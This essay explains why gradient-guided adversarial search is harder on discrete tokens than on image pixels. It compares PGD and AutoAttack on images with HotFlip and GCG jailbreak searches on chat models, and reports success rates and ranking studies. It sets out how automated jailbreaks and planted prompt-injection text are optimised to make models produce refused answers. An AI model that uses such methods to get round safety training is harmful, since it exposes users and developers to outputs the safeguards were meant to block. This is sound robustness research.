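# Why gradient-based attacks are harder and costlier over discrete tokens

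## Pixels and tokens: what the attacker can change

An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for because it makes a machine-learning model do something its developers tried to prevent. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) even made the classifier Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

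Language models have adversarial inputs too. The best known are jailbreaks, texts that get a chatbot to answer a request it was trained to refuse. People have written many of these by hand, for instance by posing as researchers who need examples of what the model should not say. Finding them by automatic search has been much harder. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute this largely to language models reading discrete units, unlike image models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still gave discrete inputs as a reason why gradient-based methods work less well on text. This explanation is right but coarse, because pixels are also discrete and attackers have little trouble with them.

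### One problem, two allowed sets

Mathematically, both attacks are the same problem. The attacker has a loss, a number that a computer can calculate for any input and that falls as the model comes closer to doing what the attacker wants. There is also an allowed set $S$, which contains the inputs the attacker may submit. The task is to find

$$\min_{x \in S}\ \text{loss}(x).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed attacks on image classifiers this way and used the allowed set as the formal statement of the attacker's power. (They write a maximum, since their attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct label. A minus sign turns one version into the other.)

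To a classifier, an image is a long list of real numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Inception v3 reads 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 numbers. The attacker starts from a particular picture $x^0$ and may move every number a little, so the allowed set is a small box around the original:

$$S_{\text{image}} = \{x : |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ 0 \le x_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every } i\}.$$

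Rando and colleagues give 8/255 as an example of such a limit $\varepsilon$, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of ordinary image files.

A language model reads tokens, which are fixed units of text such as a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The finite list of tokens that a model can read is its vocabulary, and the size $V$ of that list is often somewhere between 32,000 and 130,000, sometimes more. In the usual set-up the attacker adds a string of $L$ tokens to a request and may put any token in any position:

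$$S_{\text{text}} = \{1, \dots, V\}^L.$$

The attacker cannot change the text around the string. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a chat application inserts markers between turns, and that the user can't change these markers or the earlier turns. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of search, also defines the problem with fixed text before and after the attacker's string, but its allowed set is more general and may, for example, include only part of the vocabulary.

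That leaves the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The attacker picks a target string $t_1, \dots, t_T$ with which the answer should begin, and measures how improbable that opening is:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\,(t_i \mid c(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $c(x)$ is the whole conversation with the attacker's string $x$ in it. Zou and colleagues used this loss, and *Claudini* (2026), a paper about AI agents that invent attack algorithms, calls it the token-forcing loss. Take the harmless target "Roses are red" and suppose that each word is one token. If the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, each in the light of the ones before, the whole opening has probability 0.08 and the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A better string that lifts all three probabilities to 0.9 brings the loss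 down to about 0.32. The loss stands in for the attacker's real goal, a full answer that the model should have refused, and it can do so because a model that has begun such an answer tends to carry on with it, as Carlini and colleagues found.

With $V$ = 32,000 and $L$ = 20, the allowed set holds 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰. That is too many to try, so a search has to move from one string to a better one. Each string has 20 × 31,999 neighbours that differ from it in a single token, about 640,000. Finding a neighbour's exact loss takes one run of the model, called a forward pass, which is the basic unit for measuring an attack's compute. Some improvements need two tokens to change together, and about 195 billion strings differ from a given one in exactly two places. A vocabulary of 130,000 raises the number of one-token neighbours to 2.6 million and the number of allowed strings to about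 10¹⁰².

### Text has gradients

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each number in the input, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, sometimes just the generated text.

A white-box attacker can change an image's colour values almost exactly as the gradient indicates. If one value is 0.50 and its entry in the gradient is −2, raising it to 0.51 should lower the loss by about 0.02, and the result is still an image. The attacker adjusts all 268,203 numbers this way at once, moves any that have left the box back to its edge (the projection step), and repeats.

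A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of real numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on real numbers, and the loss is differentiable in the embeddings just as it is in pixel values. Even so, it is common to read that text does not allow gradient-based methods. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write that a discrete data space does not permit gradient-based optimisation. According to *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), standard gradient-based techniques "cannot be directly applied" to individual tokens. Both papers still use gradients, which the embeddings make possible.

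Even the lookup fits this scheme. Write a token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a single 1 to mark the token and a 0 everywhere else. If $e(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, the embedding of a one-hot vector $\pi$ is the weighted sum

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j\, e(j),$$

in which the 1 picks out one row of the table and the zeros cancel the rest. Guo and colleagues use the formula for any set of weights that form a probability distribution, with one-hot vectors as a special case. The sum is differentiable in $\pi$, so there is a gradient with one entry for every token of the vocabulary at every position, 640,000 entries for a string of 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues compute exactly this gradient in their search method, greedy coordinate gradient.

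In text, a small step in the direction given by the gradient does not lead to another valid input. Imagine a vocabulary of four tokens, *red*, *blue*, *green* and *grey*, and a string with *blue* in one position, represented by the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0). A small step that lowers the loss might lead to (0.03, 0.95, 0.02, 0). The model can process the corresponding blend of embeddings, and the loss there may well be lower, but no token in the vocabulary matches that blend. The nearest real token is *blue* itself, and going back to it undoes the step. To change the text, the attacker has to replace *blue* with a different token, such as *red* or *green*, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a paper on how to evaluate adversarial text, notes that altered word embeddings "do not necessarily map to valid words".

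### Discrete, far apart, unbounded

People often use "discrete" to refer to three different facts about attacks on text: the valid inputs are separate points, those points lie far apart, and the attacker can usually change as much of the input as they like. Only the distance between the points explains why the method used on images fails on text.

Discreteness alone does little to hinder an attack. Every colour value in an image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, so treating pixel values as real numbers is already an approximation. Carlini and Wagner solved the continuous problem and rounded afterwards. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, or 1/510 of the full range, and it made their adversarial images slightly worse. They note that rounding rarely affects the success of an older attack that changes values by a tenth of the range, but their own attacks made much smaller changes,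 so they could not ignore it. When they needed to recover the lost quality, they ran a greedy search over whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time, and it never failed for any of their attacks.

The number of possible inputs does not explain the difficulty either, because the image attacker has far more of them. Under a limit of 8/255, a colour value that is not near either end of the scale has 17 whole-number settings, so 268,203 such values give 17 to the power of 268,203 possible images. That is roughly 10 to the power of 330,000, compared with 10⁹⁰ strings in the text attack. The image attacker does not have to search through them, because a small step changes the loss by roughly the amount the gradient predicts, and one gradient gives a usable direction for every pixel at once.

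The image attacker's limit is eight times the gap between adjacent colour values, but tokens are much farther apart relative to the perturbations studied. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives figures for BERT-tiny, a very small language model with 30,522 tokens. It measures the distance between two embeddings by the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the closest pair in the vocabulary is 0.030 apart. The paper studies perturbations with a radius of 0.001, a thirtieth of that smallest distance, so the box of allowed perturbations around a token contains no other token.

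BERT-tiny is very small by current standards, and its distances do not carry over directly to other models, but larger models seem to show the same pattern. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to withstand small shifts of the embeddings. They allowed each embedding to move by 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. *LLaCO* (2026), which concerns a different way of generating text, bases part of its theory on the approximation that the directions of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart. If this approximation holds for the models Xhonneux and colleagues used, a typical other token is at least fourteen times as far away as their perturbations could reach.

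Some tokens do have close neighbours. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that many vocabularies list a word with a leading space and the same word without one as two tokens, and that their embeddings are often close together. By the paper's analysis, exchanging one for the other changes too little to alter the output significantly, so it doesn't help an attacker who wants the output to change. The paper adds that only a small fraction of replacements are so mild. Most are larger jumps, and the loss after one can be quite different from what the gradient at the original token would suggest.

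The lack of a limit on the size of the change comes more from what counts as a successful attack than from the input being text. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Image researchers therefore needed a bound on the change, and Rando and colleagues explain that they used distance in pixel values as a proxy for looking the same. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the input was. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot also has no need to disguise it, although Carlini and colleagues note that the constraints may be stricter for an attacker who plants text in, say, an email that somebody else's AI assistant will read. Attacks on text classifiers did have bounds, but these were awkward to define. Guo and colleagues wanted the altered text to keep its meaning, and gave the example of inserting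 "not", which changes a sentence by one token but can reverse its meaning.

In principle, removing the bound does not hurt the attacker. The larger set of allowed inputs contains every input in the smaller one, so the lowest loss over it is the same or lower. But removing the bound makes results harder to compare, because each experimenter has to choose a length for the attacker's string. Carlini and colleagues allowed changes to up to 30 tokens when testing earlier attacks, while *Claudini* uses strings of 30 tokens in one experiment and 15 in another. Outside the laboratory, the only limit on length is how much text the model accepts.

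## Projected gradient descent on images

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps along the gradient and returns the image to the allowed box after each one. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), simple algorithms like this one, which need little computation, broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. Researchers later tried to repeat that success on language models.

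### A single step

In work on images, the loss is usually the negative log-probability of the correct label. The attacker tries to raise this loss, so the steps go up the gradient.

Let $g$ be the gradient at the original image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the change the attacker makes. Close to $x$, the loss is nearly linear:

$$\text{loss}(x + \delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \sum_i g_i\, \delta_i.$$

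Leaving aside the limits at 0 and 1, the box allows each $\delta_i$ to lie anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. A term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$ to the loss. The best change and its effect are

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_1,$$

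where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. With three colour values, a gradient of (2, −0.5, 0.1) and a limit of 0.03, the best change is (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03), and the loss rises by 0.03 × 2.6 = 0.078. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient.

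The gain is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of colour values and $m$ is the average size of the gradient's entries, so it grows with the number of values. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values. With a limit of 8/255 and an average entry of only 0.001, each value adds about 0.00003 to the loss on average, and together they add 8.4. If the loss stayed linear that far, this would divide the probability of the correct label by more than 4,000. Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss, because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. If all the gradient's entries were equally large, the noise would typically change the loss by about 0.016.

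Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Their example classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% at a limit of 0.25. At the same limit, a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. They concluded that neural networks have adversarial inputs because the networks behave too much like linear models. Later measurements count against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. An attacker who moves far in that direction therefore does better to recompute the gradient along the way.

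### Many steps and a projection

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this by repeating the sign step with a small step size $\alpha$ and clipping the image after each one. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, who start from a random point in the box, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla \text{loss}(x^t))\big).$$

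The symbol $\Pi_S$ stands for the projection onto the allowed set $S$, which takes a point to the nearest point of the set. For a box this means clipping each value $z_i$ separately:

$$\Pi_S(z)_i = \min\{1,\ x^0_i + \varepsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x^0_i - \varepsilon,\ z_i\}\}.$$

Suppose a colour value starts at 0.50, may change by at most 0.03 in total, and moves by 0.01 at each step. After three steps upwards the value is 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back to 0.53.

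Kurakin and colleagues compared the two attacks on the Inception v3 classifier, using 50,000 photographs. The single-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest limit they tried, but larger limits barely helped until the changes began to destroy the picture. The repeated attack made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often. Mądry and colleagues attacked a classifier they had trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a limit of eight brightness levels, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%.

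The allowed images form a box, which is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed images contains only allowed images. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point inside it, so the attacker never has to choose between candidates when projecting. Clipping finds this point with a few comparisons per value, which is negligible computation next to running the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that the projection also has an explicit formula when the limit applies to Euclidean distance.

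Clipping also interferes little with raising the loss. The image was inside the box before the step, so clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel value's movement but can't reverse it. The product $g_i \delta_i$ of each value's gradient and its movement therefore stays at zero or above, and the loss doesn't fall as long as it is nearly linear over one small step.

Carlini and Wagner note that clipping pixel values to the valid range can disturb optimisers with momentum, which carry part of the previous step into the next one. They tried two other ways of keeping values between 0 and 1, including a change of variables that makes values outside that range impossible. With their best loss functions, all three methods succeeded every time and needed changes of similar size to the image.

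### Rounding to 256 levels

Rounding moves a colour value by at most half a step, which is a sixteenth of the usual limit of 8/255. By the linear estimate, the attacker could lose at most a sixteenth of the gain from a full FGSM step, and only if every rounding error worked against the attack. Errors unrelated to the gradient mostly cancel, as random noise does.

Kurakin and colleagues treated colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and changed each by one level per step. If the limit on the total change is also a whole number, every image along the way can be stored in a file without rounding. The whole search is therefore over a discrete set, and the gradient still guides it without difficulty.

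Rounding starts to matter when the changes are about as small as the gaps between levels. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) compared attacks with and without the whole-number requirement and found almost no difference when the changes were large. But some attacks look for the smallest possible change and stop just across the border between two classes, and rounding sometimes moved their images back to the correct side.

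A defender can also widen the gaps on purpose. *Dithering Defense* (2026) redraws each image with only a few levels before classifying it. The adversarial change survived almost unhindered with 20 levels but was partly disrupted with 6. If the levels are evenly spaced, the gaps are about 13 brightness steps with 20 levels and 51 with 6. Dithering also spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, so this isn't a pure test of spacing, but the result fits the idea that the size of the gaps relative to the allowed change matters. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) explains the contrast with text in much the same way: a linear approximation stays accurate within the small box of changes allowed to an image, but the distance between tokens can be too large for it.

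### A hundred thousand restarts

A method that only moves uphill on the loss may stop at a low peak and miss a much higher one elsewhere in the box. A neural network's loss has many peaks, so Mądry and colleagues had reason to expect that they could not find the best attack. They tested this on individual images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

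The runs for a given image reached similar final losses, with no extreme outliers. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped between them, so there were many separate peaks of nearly the same height.

If this holds generally, an attacker's starting point hardly matters, and a few runs reveal about as much as thousands. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD, so a network that withstood PGD should withstand all such attacks. This gave researchers a reason to treat accuracy under PGD as a measurement of the network rather than of one attacker's luck or skill. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised the name "robust accuracy" for this figure, and reporting it alongside ordinary accuracy has become standard.

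The experiment shows that the runs agree with one another, but not that they reach the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. For a few networks, a mathematical proof limits how much any attack could achieve. One MNIST classifier that Croce and Hein tested has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Two improved versions of PGD came close to that bound, reducing accuracy to 95.32% and 94.88%, but a random search without gradients came closer, at 93.97%. All of Croce and Hein's attacks combined reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so together they missed at most 64 vulnerable images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

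### Defences that hide the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that indicates which changes to the image will help the attack. If a defence spoils the gradient, PGD fails even though adversarial inputs still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

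One of these defences made the input discrete. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers' own attack for discrete inputs left a network with this encoding at 50% accuracy under a limit of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by running the network forwards with the real encoding but computing the gradient as if each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 were a gradual ramp. When the designers combined the encoding with training on adversarial images, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved without any encoding.

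The ramp is a good substitute because the levels, unlike the tokens in a vocabulary, have an order. Brightening a pixel can switch entries on but never off, so the gradient of a smooth approximation still points in the right direction.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers thought that an attack covering many of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by following the gradient averaged over random samples of those choices. PixelDefend cleaned each image with a long chain of computations, through which gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient to cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

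They also listed signs that a gradient is misleading:

- A single step works better than many.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that PGD missed.
- A larger limit doesn't bring more successes.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

The last of these cannot be real robustness, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its designers' own tests, where adversarial images made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack lowered it only to 80%.

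### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

A gradient can disappear for trivial reasons, such as the scale of the network's scores. With the usual loss, part of the gradient is multiplied by $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a raw score of 40 and the other a score of 0. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. Dividing both scores by 10 gives a probability of 0.982 and a usable gradient without changing the network's decision.

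Croce and Hein therefore replaced the usual loss with one that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The attack also adjusts its step size automatically, starting at $2\varepsilon$. Whenever progress slows, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

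AutoAttack, their standard test, runs one version of PGD with each loss. It also runs an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and a random search that needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks matters a lot on some networks. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the new loss reduced it to zero.

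Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has usable gradients, fell only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Ordinary PGD had slightly overestimated that network's robustness and
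greatly overestimated the robustness of some others.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Croce and Hein recommend their own AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

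*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for image classifiers. Researchers also continue to find misleading gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work that found them in TRADES, an established training method, under certain settings, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents a new attack designed for defences that add dummy classes to a classifier. Strong attacks often succeed even against networks built to resist them. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) kept between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

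## What a gradient says about replacing one token

An attacker on text has to replace whole tokens, so it helps to estimate how a replacement will change the loss before running the model on it. Nearly every gradient-guided attack on text makes this estimate the same way, by treating the loss as linear all the way from the old token to the new one.

### One backward pass for the whole vocabulary

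Suppose that token $u$ stands at some position of the attacker's string, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding $e(u)$. Replacing $u$ with token $v$ moves the embedding by $e(v) - e(u)$. If the loss were linear over that distance, it would change by

$$\Delta(u \to v) \approx \big(e(v) - e(u)\big) \cdot g,$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The attacker looks for the replacements with the most negative result.

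Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with *blue* at (1, 1), *red* at (3, 1), *green* at (1, 0) and *grey* at (0, 3). The current token is *blue*, and the gradient at its embedding is (−0.5, 0.2). Changing to *red* moves the embedding by (2, 0), so the predicted change in the loss is −1.0. The predicted change is −0.2 for *green* and +0.9 for *grey*. The attacker would try *red* first because it has the largest predicted decrease.

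The gradient with respect to the one-hot vector contains the same information. Its entry for token $v$ is $e(v) \cdot g$, which is −0.3 for *blue* and −1.3 for *red*, so the difference is again −1.0. An attacker can rank candidates at a single position without subtracting the current token's entry, since it is the same for all of them, but must subtract it to compare replacements at different positions.

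The estimate takes very little computation. One backward pass produces $g$ for every position of the string, and the attacker then only has to multiply these vectors by the embedding table. With 20 positions, 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion to process a single token. After the backward pass, the attacker can therefore score all 640,000 one-token replacements with less computation than the model needs for one more token of input, instead of running the model on each replacement.

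*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It represented a "flip" from character *a* to character *b* as a vector with −1 in the entry for *a* and +1 in the entry for *b*, and estimated the flip's effect from the derivative in that direction. To find flips that work well together, it used a beam search, which keeps the few most promising altered texts at each step. With beam width $b$ and at most $r$ flips, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every flip exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

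Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. Their search fooled it on more than 90% of the items, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. When 50% confidence was enough, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Replacing whole words was harder because they wanted the sentence to keep its meaning. They allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and found 41 adversarial sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. These restrictions don't apply to someone searching for a jailbreak.

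Researchers still use the formula, and not only for jailbreaks. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents planted to mislead language models that look things up. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to alter a model's written reasoning so that it is harder for other developers to train their own models on it. That method immediately makes the highest-scoring replacement. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead runs the model on the 50 tokens with the best estimates at a position before choosing one, which is worthwhile because the estimates are often badly wrong.

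### Why the estimate fails at a distance

Let $r$ be the distance between the two embeddings. The exact loss after the replacement is

$$\text{loss}(v) = \text{loss}(u) + \big(e(v) - e(u)\big) \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, r^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss, its second derivative, at some point on the straight line between the two embeddings. The estimate leaves out the last term. In a given direction, doubling the distance doubles the predicted change but, at the same curvature, quadruples the error.

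Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$, the loss is $L(e) = -e + e^2$, and the current token is at $e = 0$. The gradient there is −1 and the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the gradient's linear estimate of the loss at distance $r$ from the current token has an error of exactly $r^2$.

| Position of the new token | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −3 | +6 |

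The estimate is good for the token at 0.2 but has the wrong sign for the token at 3. An image attacker with this loss could move to 0.1, recompute the gradient, and repeat until reaching the minimum at 0.5. A text attacker whose only other tokens are at 0.2 and 3 has to jump to one of them, and the formula ranks the token at 3 first. Long jumps produce large predicted changes, so the formula tends to favour the tokens for which it is least reliable.

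Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured how well the gradient ranks replacements in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search by Zou and colleagues that shortlists replacements with the gradient and then tests some of them exactly. They compared the predicted order of the shortlisted tokens with the order of their true effects, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Over 640 samples, the coefficient was 0.044. Penalizing each token's score in proportion to its distance from the current token raised it to 0.285, so distance seems to account for part of the error, though most of the disagreement remained.

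*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, that the formula can rank a long jump in a poor direction above a short one in a good direction. This happens because a dot product is the length of the gradient times the length of the jump times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0), and two candidate tokens lie (0.5, 0) and (1, 3) away from the current one. The first is exactly downhill, with a predicted change in loss of −0.5. The second is 72 degrees away from downhill but ranks higher because its predicted change is −1. If the curvature is 2 in every direction, as in the earlier example, the first token actually lowers the loss by 0.25 and the second raises it by 9.

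Their remedy is to shortlist tokens by the cosine alone, then favour larger predicted changes when sampling from the shortlist. Compared with an otherwise similar version of GCG, the attack worked on 65% of requests rather than 55%, and the average number of steps fell from 687 to 620. All the success rates in that comparison are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test on 20 requests. If so, the improvement amounts to two requests. A new loss that penalises refusals made a much bigger difference, bringing the success rate to 100%.

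The cosine filter does not prevent overshooting. In the one-dimensional example, the token at 3 lies in the downhill direction, so it passes the first filter as easily as the token at 0.2, and the sampling step is then more likely to pick it. The two rankings also coincide if all candidates are equally far away. A distance penalty and a direction filter address different faults in the formula.

### Testing the whole ranking

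The most direct way to test the estimate is to try every token and see which ones lower the loss. Wang and colleagues did this on four open chat models from 2023 and 2024. For each of 20 harmful requests, they picked four random positions in the attached string and tried every token in the vocabulary at each one. This took 2.56 million model evaluations for each of the three models with 32,000-token vocabularies, and over 10 million for Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens. They then compared the tokens' ranking by actual loss with their ranking by gradient.

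The measure, rank-biased overlap, takes the share of tokens that appear in both lists down to a given depth, then computes a weighted average of that share over different depths. Identical lists score 1.

| Model | Gradient ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 7B | 0.507 | 0.50 |

For image models, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the corresponding score typically exceeds 0.90. They also prove that if the loss is linear, GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice, just as the fast gradient sign method is optimal for images.

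In their timing, a step that used the gradient took 85% longer than a step that picked replacements at random. This slowdown is surprisingly large, because a backward pass takes only about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If a step tests 512 candidates, as in the original GCG, computing the gradient should add less than 1% to the arithmetic. The measured slowdown must depend heavily on the implementation or the number of candidates, and may not apply to other set-ups.

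### Guided search against random search

The gradient often helped in complete attacks, even though those scores would lead one to expect almost no benefit. Wang and colleagues ran these attacks on 200 harmful requests, comparing GCG with a greedy random search, which proposes random tokens but, like GCG, keeps the best candidate after an exact test.

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | Random, 500 steps | Random, 1,000 steps |
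|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 44.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |

On Llama-2, using the gradient nearly doubled the success rate at an equal number of steps. The difference was 51 requests out of 200, more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral and Vicuna were so easy to attack that both methods succeeded at least 98.5% of the time, which is too close to 100% for a useful comparison.

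Each GCG step takes 85% longer than a random step, so 500 GCG steps take as long as 925 random steps. At equal running time, GCG's lead on Llama-3 disappears, since random search reached 47.0% after 1,000 steps, slightly above GCG's 44.5% after 500. On Llama-2, the lead shrinks from 25.5 points to about 16. A faster backward pass would preserve more of GCG's advantage.

Other comparisons found no advantage from using the gradient. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) ran GCG with and without gradient guidance to make models produce a chosen target string. The average loss curves were nearly the same, and the differences between guided and unguided runs clustered around zero. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that plant text to make an AI agent follow the attacker's instructions. On a Qwen model, GCG with random replacements did about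 as well as the original, and sometimes better. The paper suggests this is because the loss is so irregular in this setting that local information helps less than broad exploration.

These results don't contradict the one on Llama-2, since the models and tasks were different. Together they suggest that the gradient's value varies a great deal between targets. To isolate that value, a comparison must change only the proposals. *How Perturbations Propagate* pairs each adversarial replacement with one random token at the same position, which shows how much worse a deliberate choice is than an accidental one. It doesn't isolate the gradient's value, because the adversarial token was chosen using an exact test as well as the gradient.

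### How a poor ranking can give a useful shortlist

Part of the explanation is that the overlap score appears to give roughly equal weight to every depth, down to the bottom of the list. If both lists are in random order, the expected overlap at a given depth equals that depth as a share of the vocabulary, so with 32,000 tokens it is 1% at a depth of 320 and 50% at a depth of 16,000. The average over all depths is 0.50, which matches the score Wang and colleagues report for random rankings.

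GCG uses only the top-ranked tokens at each position, typically 256. If the gradient put the best 256 of 32,000 tokens in perfect order and ranked all the others at random, an equally weighted average would be only about 0.535. The measured scores of 0.503 to 0.517 show that the gradient ranks the vocabulary as a whole very badly, but it could still carry a fair amount of information about the top tokens.

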